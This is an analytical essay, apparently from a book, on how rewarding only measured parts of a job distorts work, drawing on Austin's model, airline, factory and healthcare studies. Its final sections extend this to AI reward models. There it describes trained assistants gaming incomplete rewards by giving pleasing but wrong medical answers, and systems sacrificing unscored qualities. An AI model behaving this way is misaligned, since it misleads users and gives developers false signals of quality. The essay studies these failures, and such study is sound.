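Canice Prendergast's 1999 review of research on incentives in firms found little conclusive evidence of crowding out. The experiments make it a real possibility for interesting work, but a manager can't use them to predict how far motivation would fall. Partial supervision can survive a drop from 0.6 to 0.5, but not one to 0.2.

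### Measuring in order to learn

A manager who relies on delegation may still want numbers. Austin describes two forms of informational measurement. One helps people improve a process. The engineer Frederick Taylor found that men loading coal and iron ore moved more in a day when they lifted less than their maximum each time. The other form helps people coordinate, as when a print shop tracks its paper stock to avoid running out or buying too much.

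Supporters of measurement often compare a manager to a pilot who relies on cockpit instruments. Robert Kaplan and David Norton used the comparison in 1992 to argue for the balanced scorecard, a set of measures that covers more than finance. Austin objects that the parts of an organization, unlike the parts of an airplane, know that somebody is measuring them. He suggests a more accurate cockpit, in which gremlins work the wing flaps and the fuel supply and also control the instrument readings. The gremlins fear that the pilot will replace them if the readings look bad. Austin writes that such a plane might fly into a mountain while the pilot believed that all was well.

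A manager can promise to use the numbers only for learning, but staff have good reason to doubt the promise. The same figure for a late software project can help a manager decide whether to add people to it, how to plan the next one, or whose salary to raise. The manager may also leave, or may have a superior who never made the promise. Unless trust is unusually high, staff will therefore prepare for the possibility of being judged by the figure, which makes it less accurate.

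Good intentions do not always prevent this. One of Austin's interviewees described an organization whose staff measured their own work, posted charts of the results on a wall, compared them, and used them to improve. One day a senior executive walked past, asked what the charts were, and was delighted. He circled one group's numbers in red, wrote "great work" and signed his name. The charts came down the next day, and nobody put any up again, because his praise had shown that people at the top were now reading them as a ranking.

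The charts did work until the executive arrived, so Code Arcana goes too far in concluding that informational measurement of people does not exist. Austin and Larkey suggest that workers, not managers, should be the main users of such figures, much as a sprinter trains with a stopwatch. For public service, Frey, Homberg and Osterloh (2013) likewise recommend exploratory use of output measures instead of performance pay, along with careful staff selection, socialization, and awards.

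A few companies seem to combine measurement for learning with rewards. At Codman & Shurtleff, a division of Johnson & Johnson, managers discussed the figures at length with the people responsible for them, and only the person who had to meet a target could change it. Austin and Larkey are not sure why the combination did not crowd out motivation. They allow that such systems may be harmful in ways that have not appeared yet.

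### Airline delays without blame

The best example of managers giving up on assigning blame in detail comes from a study of aircraft departures at nine sites of four airlines. Jody Hoffer Gittell led the research, and she and Austin describe it in another chapter of Neely's volume.

Airlines normally assign every late departure to the group that caused it, such as the gate agents, baggage handlers, flight attendants or cabin cleaners. Managers use the record to evaluate people and improve the process. At several airlines, headquarters also limited how many delays, mishandled bags and complaints each local manager could have.

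Staff spent a lot of time arguing over the codes, and blamed the weather or air traffic control when they could. One manager joked about how obscure some of the codes were, yet some problems still had no code, and staff charged those to the last group off the plane. At one airline this gave people a reason to stay away from an aircraft that was running late, even when their help might have got it out on time. A safety coordinator there, whom the chapter calls Tom Dag, got around this by announcing that he would take the blame for the delay himself, and colleagues then came to help.

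The airline with the best overall record for delays, bags and complaints had introduced a "team delay", a code that staff could use when groups disagreed about the cause of a delay or had failed to work together. It became the code they used most for delays within their control. When a departure looked difficult, they sometimes agreed in advance to use it, so that everybody could concentrate on the aircraft. The company's records became less detailed, but staff were more willing to discuss what had gone wrong.

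Headquarters at this airline was also vague about how it judged local managers. When asked how the company measured his performance, one manager laughed and said he did not know, though he expected to hear if he was doing badly. Another said executives would call the next day if they had questions about a decision.

Austin and Gittell think trust explains the results. In their view, by giving up the means to assign blame, managers made themselves vulnerable to staff who might take advantage, and staff responded by caring more about the airline's goals. But a simpler explanation requires no change in motivation. Arguing over codes and avoiding late aircraft are ways of manipulating a measure, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewards should be weaker where manipulation wastes resources.

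The case doesn't show which explanation is right. It rests largely on what employees said, without figures for delays before and after the new code, and the best airline probably differed from the others in many other ways. Austin and Gittell acknowledge that anecdotes can't be conclusive, and that people may leave the work to others when nobody is individually responsible. The case is evidence for loosening the link between a number and blame, but not for dropping the number, because the airline still counted delays and its executives still watched results.

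### Why knowledge work is hard to measure completely

Knowledge work is work that creates value mostly through ideas and symbols, such as designing software. Austin and Larkey give three conditions that a useful measure of it has to meet, any of which can fail:

- *Measurability*: someone can express the important aspects of the work in a reasonably simple number.
- *Attributability*: someone can trace the number to the person, group or process that caused it.
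- *Evaluability*: someone can tell whether the number is good or bad.

Software quality often fails the first condition. Defects are easy to count, but customers care whether a program suits their purpose. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, examine a measure that looks more direct, the average time a program runs before it fails. A professional secretary may rarely see a word processor fail, while an occasional typist who uses it in odd ways sees it fail often, so the average doesn't describe either person's experience.

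It isn't always clear what counts as a failure, either. In a 1981 word processor, the command "DL" deleted a line, but "DS" deleted the whole screen. Another pair of commands used "S" for "sentence", so some people typed "DS" to delete a sentence and lost hours of work, even though the program had worked as its manual described.

Attribution is difficult because people in this kind of work depend on each other. A programmer can improve her own figures by leaving awkward problems for a colleague, and their manager may then see one good performer and one bad one. Evaluation is difficult because the product is often the first of its kind, so there is nothing to compare it with. Last year's figures are little help if the process has changed since.

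Knowledge workers also tend to understand the work better than their managers. If a computer error shuts down a factory, perhaps only two or three people will know what happened, and they can argue for the version that suits them. A manager who watched them all day would still not know whom to believe. For this reason, Austin and Larkey doubt that choosing better measures can always solve the problem.

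Austin and Larkey also point out that ability varies enormously in this kind of work, so finding capable people may matter more than getting them to work harder. Economists have argued that strong performance pay attracts better workers. Austin and Larkey reply that if the measures are incomplete, such pay may instead attract people who are good at exploiting the measures.

Their argument applies less to routine office work, which can be as easy to count as factory work. But Tom DeMarco observed that companies are quick to automate such work, which leaves people with the parts that are harder to measure.

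### Why dysfunction lasts

In *Chapter Fourteen. How Dysfunction Arises and Persists*, Austin points out that lasting dysfunction is a puzzle if, as economists usually assume, everyone does what is best for them. If a reward scheme makes an organization worse off, the principal ought to notice and drop it, but principals in such cases do not do what his model recommends.

One reason is that a partial scheme can look complete, especially at first. Suppose the interviewer's manager thinks that interviewing is the whole job. The first increases in her target raise the value of her day's work and barely reduce her search, so he seems to be right and keeps raising the target. After several of these apparent successes, value begins to fall, but the count of interviews keeps rising. If placements also depend on the economy, he can easily blame the decline on that.

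People who could tell a manager that his measures are incomplete have little reason to. According to Austin and Larkey, dysfunction in the cases that Blau and others studied stayed hidden from the people who designed and used the measures, often until something went badly wrong. Some employees lied, but others only wrote optimistic reports or left out a detail. Helpful employees can hide the problem too. Every time Tom Dag took the blame for a delay and got a plane out on time, he made his airline's system of delay codes look better than it was. In *The Difficulty of Software Measurement* (1999), Austin recalls telling a conference of software measurement specialists that people sometimes assume things are working when they are not.

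Austin's *earnest* explanation of dysfunction is that principals honestly mistake partial supervision for full supervision. He thinks the standardization reflex and an exaggerated respect for numbers encourage the mistake. Misleading comparisons with machines add to it. The Software Productivity Consortium, an industry group, compared its measurement system to a thermostat. But a thermostat measures exactly what it is meant to control, and the air in a room, unlike a worker, doesn't change its behavior to get a better reading.

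The *cynical* explanation is that principals know or suspect that a scheme does harm and keep it because they benefit. Austin considers it in Chapter Fifteen, *The Cynical Explanation of Dysfunction*, because he finds honest error hard to believe when the same managers repeatedly redesign a job, measure it and see the scheme fail. A principal is usually also somebody's agent, so a manager whose superiors look at the interview count gains when it rises, even if no more people find jobs. At one of the airlines, the human resources manager said that headquarters judged local managers on their numbers and not on how they got them.

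Outsiders can also benefit from flawed measurement. In chapter seventeen, *The Measurement Disease*, Austin examines three popular methods of evaluating management: the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, ISO 9000 certification, and a rating system for software developers. He considers all three flawed and says it is not hard to find people who profit from keeping such methods in use.

Austin's interviews with software measurement experts fit the earnest explanation better. He chose software because interest in measurement was high in the field, although his model suggested that software work was poorly suited to control by measurement. He asked each of the eight experts 26 open-ended questions, according to *Chapter Sixteen. Interviews with Software Measurement Experts*. Most recommended treating projects partly as experiments, with measurements built in to learn from, and most also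 accepted measurement for coordinating work. Several repeated the cockpit comparison. Capers Jones compared managers to doctors taking a patient's pulse and blood pressure.

Some of the experts expected the same system both to motivate people and to provide accurate information. Austin thinks this combination produces dysfunction unless the measures are perfect. If leading specialists sincerely believed one system could do both, ordinary managers could easily have made the same mistake.

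The interviews show what eight experts thought, not how often measurement programs fail. Austin estimated that at most twenty other people in the world had comparable standing in the field, so eight was a large sample of such experts, but he did not check their advice against their clients' results. Osterloh and Frey cite the interviews as evidence that performance measurement is highly counterproductive in complex software work, but the interviews are too weak to support that claim.

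Repeated failure is also weaker evidence of cynicism than Austin suggests. The measured figures may improve after each repair to a scheme, so an honest manager may believe each repair worked, even when an outsider sees that the scheme keeps failing. The managers in Blau's employment office responded to the harm they saw by adding indicators, which looks like an honest attempt to fix it. Cynicism and honest error can also coexist in one organization, if a manager who gains from good numbers finds it easy to believe them.

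The remedy for an earnest manager is information from outside the scheme, for example from employers who can say whether anyone from the office has contacted them lately. More information won't change what a cynical manager does until the people who judge the manager start asking those employers too.

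## Tests in factories, nursing homes and clinics

Writers on measurement retell the cases of Blau's office, Soviet glass and Sears because something went wrong in each, so these cases can't show how often rewarding part of a job does harm. Economists have since looked for places where they could compare people with and without such a reward and also check the unrewarded work.

These comparisons can show distortion if the researcher has a record of the unrewarded work. Dysfunction is much harder to show, because the researcher also needs a group without the scheme and a way to weigh a gain on one part of the job against a loss on another.

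### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

The experiment closest to Austin's model took place between 2009 and 2012 at five electronics and clock factories in Fujian, China. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) studied 126 workers who packed GPS attachments and wall clocks, assembled alarm devices or fitted parts into clock mechanisms. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 percent of the products. They didn't record who had made each product, so nobody could trace careless work to the person responsible.

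The researchers hired inspectors to do that. The inspectors checked every worker's products in a separate room or after working hours, and recorded each person's mistakes hour by hour. The workers didn't know about the inspections or the experiment.

Each session usually lasted three days. The first was an ordinary working day. On the second, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24 percent higher than normal output. The other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. On the third day the two groups swapped.

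Three of the factories normally paid an hourly wage. The other two paid a piece rate, a fixed amount for each unit produced, and their workers responded very differently from the hourly workers.

| Normal pay | Arrangement | Units per hour | Mistakes, as a share of possible mistakes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hourly wage (64 workers) | Ordinary day | 67.8 | 1.90% |
| | Thank-you letter | 89.4 | 2.37% |
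| | Bonus | 117.1 | 3.16% |
| Piece rate (62 workers) | Ordinary day | 568.1 | 0.13% |
| | Thank-you letter | 575.5 | 0.12% |
| | Bonus | 594.7 | 0.13% |

(The ordinary day was longer at some factories than at others, so the comparison between the two letters is more reliable.)

Workers on an hourly wage produced 31 percent more with the bonus than with the thank-you letter, and their rate of mistakes rose by a third. The paper reports a 97 percent increase in mistakes, but that figure is a difference in logarithms. About a quarter of the hourly records showed no mistakes, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every rate before taking logarithms. The plain averages give a better idea of the size of the effect, though they are less certain. Across all 126 workers, the difference in average mistakes between the bonus and the letter fell just short of statistical significance.

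Workers on a piece rate produced only about 4 percent more with the bonus, and their mistakes did not measurably increase. Hong and colleagues (2018) kept this contrast as a main result in the journal version of the study. They suggest that piece-rate workers were already working almost as fast as they could. These workers were also always rewarded for quantity, so the experiment can't show how the piece rate itself affected their care.

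The thank-you letter itself raised output by about 10 percent on average, almost entirely among workers on an hourly wage, and even among those who had not yet seen the bonus offer. The researchers compare this to the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people work harder when someone pays attention to them. They also argue that the letter didn't make workers more careless. That is less clear, because their logarithmic analysis shows no increase in mistakes but the plain averages show a significant one.

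The bonus clearly caused distortion among workers on an hourly wage, but it probably didn't cause dysfunction. For every 100 products these workers made with the thank-you letter, they made 131 with the bonus. If each product can have only one mistake, mistakes rose from about 2.4 to 4.1, and customers would lose overall only if one mistake did as much harm as 17 products did good. Some products could have more mistakes. At the alarm factory, each worker plugged in a circuit, attached a label, brushed some parts, folded the instructions and packed the box. With five possible mistakes per product and the same average mistake rates, the bonus would be harmful overall if one mistake did more harm than about three and a half products did good. A badly folded instruction sheet doesn't do that much harm, but an alarm that fails during a burglary might.

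This is a rough calculation from averages over different factories, but Hong and colleagues found that output minus defects rose in every version of their own analysis. A factory that paid for such a scheme itself might still lose money, because the bonuses came to about 40 percent of normal pay and output rose by less than that. The bonus lasted only a day, which left no time for customers to complain or for workers' motivation to change.

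### Unrewarded work that somebody can see

Many earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality when employers rewarded quantity. Hong and colleagues think this is because those employers could see the quality. Tanjim Hossain and John List had earlier offered bonuses for quantity in one of the same Fujian factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and quality did not fall. In a well-known study of workers paid for each car windshield they installed, anyone who did a poor job had to reinstall the windshield at their own expense.

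The *Journal of Public Economics* paid some of its referees, the experts who review submitted papers, to send in their reports before a deadline. The reports arrived sooner, and the recommendations to the editor, who knew the referees' names, were as good as before. The reports to the papers' authors, who did not know the referees' names, became slightly shorter.

Austin counts better prospects as a reward, so a worker whose boss can see careless work is already under some supervision for quality, even if the contract mentions only quantity. Studies of such workers therefore don't test partial supervision very well. This explanation could be used to dismiss any unwelcome result, but the factory results offer some support for it, since mistakes increased where managers could not trace them and quality did not fall where managers could see it.

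In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) found that workers on a piece rate did better work than workers on a flat wage, which Austin's model doesn't explain. Their explanation is that workers are unsure how closely an employer can check their work. An employer who offers a piece rate seems to be good at checking, so the workers take more care with quality as well.

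On this account, the workers mistake partial supervision for full supervision, as Austin's earnest managers do. Here the mistake helps the employer, but it seems unlikely to last in a permanent job, where workers have time to learn what their employer really checks, as the staff in Blau's office did.

Kindness from an employer can have a similar effect to a bonus. *For love or money?*, a field experiment by Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy, compared money with gifts and secretly measured every part of the workers' effort. Workers who received a gift responded by putting more effort into what their employer could see and less into what the employer could not. Under delegation, then, an employee who wants to please the boss may neglect the same things as one who wants a bonus. Other experiments had different results. Hong and colleagues cite one in which generous piece rates led workers to improve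 quality that their pay did not depend on, and another in which a high flat wage improved the quality of data entry without changing the quantity.

An employer who can see work that the contract doesn't reward can still pay for it voluntarily. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt tested this in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model* (2004), a laboratory experiment in which participants played principals and agents. The agent divided effort between two tasks. The principal could see both but could make a binding promise of pay only for the first, so the principal had to choose between a piece rate for that task and a voluntary bonus for the work as a whole.

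Many principals paid substantial bonuses to agents who had worked hard on both tasks, and agents worked hard because they expected to be rewarded. If everyone were selfish, no principal would have paid the bonus once the work was done, and agents, expecting no bonus, would have done as little as possible. Almost all the agents with a piece rate concentrated on the first task and neglected the second. Most principals foresaw this and offered the bonus instead.

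The experiment supports using judgment alongside statistics, as in the agency that Blau studied. But it compares two kinds of reward, so it doesn't show that a piece rate is worse than no reward. The principals could also see exactly what the agents had done on both tasks, which managers of knowledge workers often can't.

Hong and colleagues advise employers who can't reward every part of a job to at least observe the unrewarded parts, and perhaps to publicize how well people do them. But if customers act on a published score, publishing it is also a reward.

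### Nursing homes with published scores

Under its Nursing Home Quality Initiative, the US government began publishing nursing homes' quality scores for some aspects of care but not others. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the published scores then improved, while scores for the unpublished aspects got worse. Demand for places also began to respond to the published scores, so homes had a financial reason to improve them even without a bonus.

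Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality. This suggests that they moved effort from one kind of care to another, as Austin's model predicts, rather than just cutting back on care the public couldn't see.

Lu found in a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, that nonprofit homes responded to disclosure as strongly as for-profit homes. Their quality also improved on the disclosed aspects and declined on those with less disclosure. Nonprofit homes might be expected to care more about residents, so this is some evidence against relying on internal motivation to protect the unmeasured parts of a job. The evidence is not very strong, though, because a home's legal status is a poor guide to how much its managers and nurses care.

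The published scores may also have improved more than the care did. Lu (2023) warned a US Senate committee that medical providers may choose patients who will improve their scores and neglect whatever the scores don't measure. A later rating system, introduced in 2008, gives nursing homes one to five stars. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of inaccurate self-reporting by nursing homes, found no direct evidence of false reports but described them as a strong possibility. If homes reported some improvements that never happened, residents gained less on the measured aspects of care than the figures suggest.

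Nursing homes can also shift effort between periods. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, studied a central inspection of homes and found strong improvements in several core aspects of care, but nearly all of these improvements disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The government measures the right things but only at certain times, so the unmeasured part of the job is care during the rest of the year.

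The inspection ratings still predicted which homes gave better care, though they were unlikely to show how good that care usually was. Even a distorted measure can be useful for informational measurement, because it can still rank homes correctly if they all prepare for the inspector to a similar degree.

None of these nursing home studies can show whether residents became worse off overall. Lu found that some scores improved and others worsened, and there is no obvious way to weigh the gains against the losses. For the inspections, the answer depends on whether care later falls below its earlier level. If it only returns to that level, residents gain briefly and lose nothing.

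### Bonuses for doctors in California

A large California program had weaker effects than its supporters or critics might have expected. PacifiCare, one of the biggest health insurers in the United States, paid groups of doctors a fixed amount per patient. In 2002 it announced bonuses for groups that reached targets on five measures, such as the share of women screened for cervical cancer. PacifiCare supplied only about 15 percent of the revenue these groups received from fixed per-patient payments, and its bonuses had little effect. A year later it joined five other insurers in a common program. The six insurers supplied about 60 percent of that revenue, and the possible bonus for an average group became roughly ten times as large.

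*Can you get what you pay for?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) followed 14 measures of care from 2000 to 2004, including some that no insurer rewarded. It compared the Californian groups with groups in Oregon and Washington, where PacifiCare published the same scores but paid no bonuses. The table gives the program's effect in its first two years, in percentage points.

| Measure of care | Rewarded by the common program? | First year | Second year |
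|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cervical cancer screening | Yes | +3.5 | +6.0 |
| Breast cancer screening | Yes | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Appropriate asthma medication | Yes | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Chlamydia screening | Only in the second year | −5.3 | −1.6 |
| Use of preferred antibiotics | No, but PacifiCare paid a small bonus | −2.8 | −3.4 |
| Appropriate use of antibiotics | No | −2.1 | −4.0 |
| Management of cholesterol-lowering drugs | No | +0.1 | +0.4 |

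Only four results meet the usual standard of statistical significance: both for cervical cancer screening, the first for chlamydia and the second for preferred antibiotics. Mullen and colleagues concluded that the program neither greatly improved care nor notably disrupted it. Hong and colleagues cite the study as finding no noticeable effect on either rewarded or unrewarded care.

The figures for chlamydia don't fit that summary. Screening had already fallen by 2.5 points under PacifiCare's own bonuses, and it fell further when the rewards for other screenings grew. A drop of five points is large because the average screening rate was between 10 and 30 percent. In the groups' own records, chlamydia screening recovered once the insurers began to pay for it. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a study with about 60 separate estimates.

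The drop also contradicted the researchers' prediction. They had reasoned that a clinic could improve all its screening rates at once, for instance with a computer system that reminds patients to come in. Groups that did well on chlamydia screening also tended to do well on cervical cancer screening. But adding another test to the system still costs something, and nobody paid the groups to add one that wasn't rewarded. A manager who looked only at the correlation between the two rates would have expected a reward for one to improve the other.

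Judging the program as a whole requires comparing the value of different tests. The cervical cancer measure covered women aged 21 to 64, and the chlamydia measure covered those aged 16 to 26. If a medical group had equally many women of every age, the first-year changes would mean about 26 extra cervical screenings for every 10 lost chlamydia screenings. This would be a net loss only if the lost screenings were much more valuable than the extra ones.

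Health outcomes could in principle settle the matter, but they depend on many things besides bonuses and may take years to change. Hospital readmissions and emergency visits for asthma didn't clearly get worse, and Mullen and colleagues saw no sign of net harm in these measures. The comparison groups' scores were already published, so the study shows the effect of adding bonuses to publicity, not the effect of measurement itself.

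### Weaker fees for specialists in Quebec

Quebec tried roughly the opposite. Until 1999, most medical specialists there received a fee for each service and nothing for teaching or administration. The provincial government then offered them an alternative that paid 300 Canadian dollars for each half day worked, plus fees that averaged 41 percent of the old ones. A hospital department could switch only if all its doctors agreed.

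*Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives* (Dumont, Fortin and colleagues, 2008) compared 423 specialists who switched to the new pay with 1,697 who kept the old fees. Those who switched already provided fewer services and taught more before the change, so a simple comparison would have mixed the effect of the new pay with existing differences between the doctors. The study therefore tracked changes in each doctor's work from 1996 to 2000.

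| Part of the job | Old pay | New pay | Change after switching |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Billable services | Full fee | Reduced fee | −6.2% |
| Time with patients | Only through fees | Payment for time, plus reduced fees | −1.1 hours a week |
| Teaching and administration | None | Payment for time | +0.5 hours a week |
| Research | None | None | −0.8 hours a week |

The number of services fell by more than the time spent with patients, so each service took about 3.6 percent longer. Doctors may have been rushing under the old system and now took more care, or, as Dumont and colleagues point out, they may only have taken longer breaks between patients. The increase disappears when the comparison group is general practitioners, although they were a worse match because their hours had been following a different trend before the reform.

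The decline in research is easier to interpret. Neither pay system rewarded research, which hospitals or government grants usually funded separately. Once specialists could earn money for teaching and administration, they gave up that money when they did research instead, so the government had made one gap in the rewards worse by correcting another. Pediatricians, who reacted more strongly than most other specialists, cut their research by two hours a week.

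The study can't show whether patients benefited, because it had no data on waiting times or health. Specialists in Quebec had long waiting lists, so longer appointments for some patients may have meant longer waits for others. The doctors who switched also earned about 8 percent more while working an hour less each week. Better data would still show only whether strong fees were worse than weak ones, because all of these doctors earned some fees.

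### When rewarded and unrewarded work compete

None of these studies shows that a scheme left customers worse off than no scheme would have, but only the factory experiment was well placed to test this. It had workers who were not rewarded for quantity, a complete record of their mistakes, and two results simple enough to weigh against each other. Companies could use profit as the common measure of value that doctors and nursing homes lack. Profit rose in the retail bank that added sales figures to its managers' judgment, but its staff already received bonuses, so that study did not compare the scheme with having no rewards either.

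The evidence for distortion is much stronger, although distortion doesn't appear everywhere. In 2004, Britain's National Health Service introduced bonuses for general practitioners that averaged about $133,000 per practice, far more than most American bonuses. According to an early evaluation that Mullen and colleagues cite, rewarded and unrewarded aspects of care improved by about the same amount. Hong and colleagues report that bonuses for teachers in Kenya and India raised students' performance in the rewarded areas without harming the others. In an experiment that paid students for good academic results, only the low-achieving students did worse on unrewarded work.

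Theory allows for such results when effort on one task makes another easier, or at least doesn't make it harder. In Britain, very large bonuses may have paid for staff and equipment that improved care in general. The Californian groups could have used their reminder systems to improve care in general too, but their bonuses may have been too small to make them think beyond the tests that earned bonuses. If so, whether two tasks compete depends on how people choose to pursue the reward as well as on the tasks themselves.

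With a moderate target, the interviewer had enough spare time to largely keep up her search for vacancies, but spare time doesn't always prevent the problem. The Fujian workers on an hourly wage evidently had some slack, since a thank-you letter was enough to make them work faster, yet they made more mistakes when they earned a bonus for speed. An interviewer can look for vacancies after finishing her interviews, but a worker can't go back at the end of the day and take more care over a clock she packed too quickly. Before introducing such a bonus, a factory could secretly check a small group's work for a few days, as the researchers did.

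## Reward models that score some qualities and not others

A reward model can leave out a quality, much as the Fujian bonus left out mistakes. Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer medical questions, using a reward model that scores answers on how clear and friendly they sound but hardly at all on whether they are correct. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the people who compared pairs of answers had no time to check the facts, the reward model learned mostly about tone from their choices.

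Each part of Austin's model has a rough counterpart in this kind of training.

| Austin's model | Employment office | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Managers | Developers |
| Customer | Job seekers and employers | Users |
| Agent | Interviewer | The system in training |
| Measure | Count of interviews | Score from the reward model |
| Limit on effort | Ten-hour day | Length of an answer, computing time, capacity to learn |
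| No supervision | Flat wage | Behavior before reward training |

The qualities compete only because effort is limited. An assistant with 200 words for an answer can use them for reassurance or to explain when the advice doesn't apply. This limit is less strict than the length of a working day, since developers can allow longer answers. When no limit applies, training can improve the tone without making answers less correct.

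Users are more involved than the job seekers in Blau's office, because their ratings may help to train the reward model. Those ratings add users' judgments to the measure, but only the ones they can make on the spot. A patient can tell right away whether an answer is friendly but may never find out whether it was correct.

### Where the match fails

A reward could get the interviewer to work longer hours, but an AI system doesn't get tired and has no spare hours to work. Reward training can instead make its answers useful more often. A model that has only learned to predict text may give a useful answer to one question in three, and after reward training it can usually give one. That improvement can outweigh a distortion, just as longer hours can.

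Unlike the interviewer, the model may also start with no tendency to please the user. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question by writing five more questions. Almost any sensible reward would improve such a model, and Kaner made a similar argument about employees who were never going to do the unmeasured work. The model has more good qualities to lose if developers have first trained it to imitate good answers written by people.

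Pay influences an interviewer's choices, and she may go back to her old habits when a bonus ends, whereas training changes an AI system's dispositions, and the changes remain after the developers stop using the reward model. Crowding out is a possible side effect of rewarding people, but a reward model works by replacing the system's old dispositions with new ones. Training on a few qualities might weaken a general tendency to be helpful or strengthen it.

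Developers avoid some of the principal's problems. They don't have to compensate the system for tiredness or risk. They can also keep a copy of the system from before reward training and put the same questions to both versions to see what the training changed, whereas a manager can only estimate what the staff would have done without an incentive scheme. Developers still have to judge the answers, which is hard if they, like the raters, can't tell which are correct.

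### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers often add a term to the training objective that penalizes the system for behaving differently from the model it started as. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe this as a common restraint on language models. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL penalty*. If the starting model gives an answer *x* with probability *P*₀(*x*) and the trained system gives it with probability *P*(*x*), the penalty is the sum over all answers of

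*P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*P*₀(*x*)).

The penalty is zero if the two behave identically. The goal of training is to find the probabilities that maximize *s* times the average score, minus the penalty. The number *s* is the *optimization strength*, which is how far training pushes the system toward higher reward. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e* raised to the power of *s* times that answer's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

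Suppose the medical assistant starts out giving useless answers 60 percent of the time, accurate ones 35 percent, and pleasing but wrong ones 5 percent. The reward model scores these answers 0, 2 and 3. Their value to the user is 0, 1 and −1.

| Optimization strength | Useless | Accurate | Pleasing but wrong | Average score | Average value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (starting model) | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.30 |
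| 0.5 | 34% | 54% | 13% | 1.45 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 14% | 62% | 24% | 1.95 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2% | 48% | 51% | 2.48 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0% | 11% | 89% | 2.89 | −0.77 |

Weak training helps because it replaces useless answers mostly with accurate ones, which were already common. Stronger training then replaces accurate answers with pleasing ones. Above a strength of about 1.3, the score keeps rising but users are worse off than with the untrained model, which is dysfunction in the strict sense. A manager who set too high a target for interviewing caused the same effect.

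The KL penalty has no exact equivalent in Austin's model. Tiredness grows with the total amount of work, whereas the penalty grows as behavior moves away from the starting model's, even if the change is an improvement. If the starting model divides its effort well, the penalty acts a little like internal motivation because it helps preserve qualities that nobody scores. If the starting model is often wrong, the penalty helps preserve its errors too. The penalty may be most similar to a principal keeping the commission small.

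The KL penalty is also a fairly weak barrier against rare behavior. Making one answer certain incurs a penalty of log(1/*p*), where *p* is the answer's starting probability. The penalty is 6.9 for an answer the starting model gives once in a thousand times and 13.8 for one it gives once in a million, so the second answer needs only twice the advantage in score even though it is a thousand times rarer.

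### Multitask theory reaches AI rewards

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) were the first to apply multitask theory to this problem in detail, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They compared a reward function to an employment contract. Contracts are almost always incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation or because a court couldn't verify some of the facts. They argued that gaps in AI rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so developers should work out which incomplete reward is best.

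In principle, an AI system has the same goal as its designer, because the designer sets it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that this changes as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want. The system then gets a high reward in ways that leave the designer worse off, even if it is far too simple to work against anyone deliberately.

Fetching coffee involves two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anybody in the break room, but a designer may think of it as one. Developers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to score how well the car accommodates other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield follow Holmstrom and Milgrom in suggesting that designers reward speed less than would otherwise be best, and sometimes leave an easily measured result out of the reward.

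The advice needs some adjustment for AI. A contractor on a flat wage still does some useful work, but a model learns nothing from a training run that gives every answer the same score. The equivalent of a flat wage is therefore to release the starting model as it is, which is sensible only if that model is already good.

They also borrow the idea of selling the firm to the agent, which resembles franchising a restaurant. A system that tags photographs on a social network could be rewarded not only for correct tags but also for the network's size, advertising revenue and employee retention. An offensive tag would probably hurt all three. These measures would cover harms that nobody had listed, but they respond slowly, depend on much besides the tags, and reflect the company's interests more closely than the users'.

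People use laws and customs to fill the gaps in a contract. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because she knows that breaking it would bring blame, a claim for damages or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal is that AI systems will need a way to consult the same laws and customs. Language models have since learned a great deal about such customs from text, so knowledge is less of an obstacle than it was in 2018, but a system can know that people value the vase and still have learned from its rewards to ignore it.

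### When an omission causes unlimited loss

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offered an analogy but proved no theorem themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved one in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each attribute also has a floor, or minimum level. The system's only objective is the reward, and it keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as possible.

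Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. For illustration, suppose those two start at 1, the other two start at 7, and training raises the rewarded pair equally.

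| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Total value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

The final step raises the reward by 0.14 and lowers the total value by 1.9. The system takes this step because lowering diversity or well-being frees resources for something the reward includes, as long as the quality being lowered is above its lowest useful level.

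This need not leave people worse off than at the start. If the original ranking had wasted most of its users' attention, with attributes of 1, 1, 3 and 3, the total would have risen from 8 to 14.1. Unlimited loss depends on two conditions:

- For any level of value, the possible worlds that are worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must make the world impossible or worse than that level.
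- At least one attribute that the reward doesn't mention must have a low enough floor.

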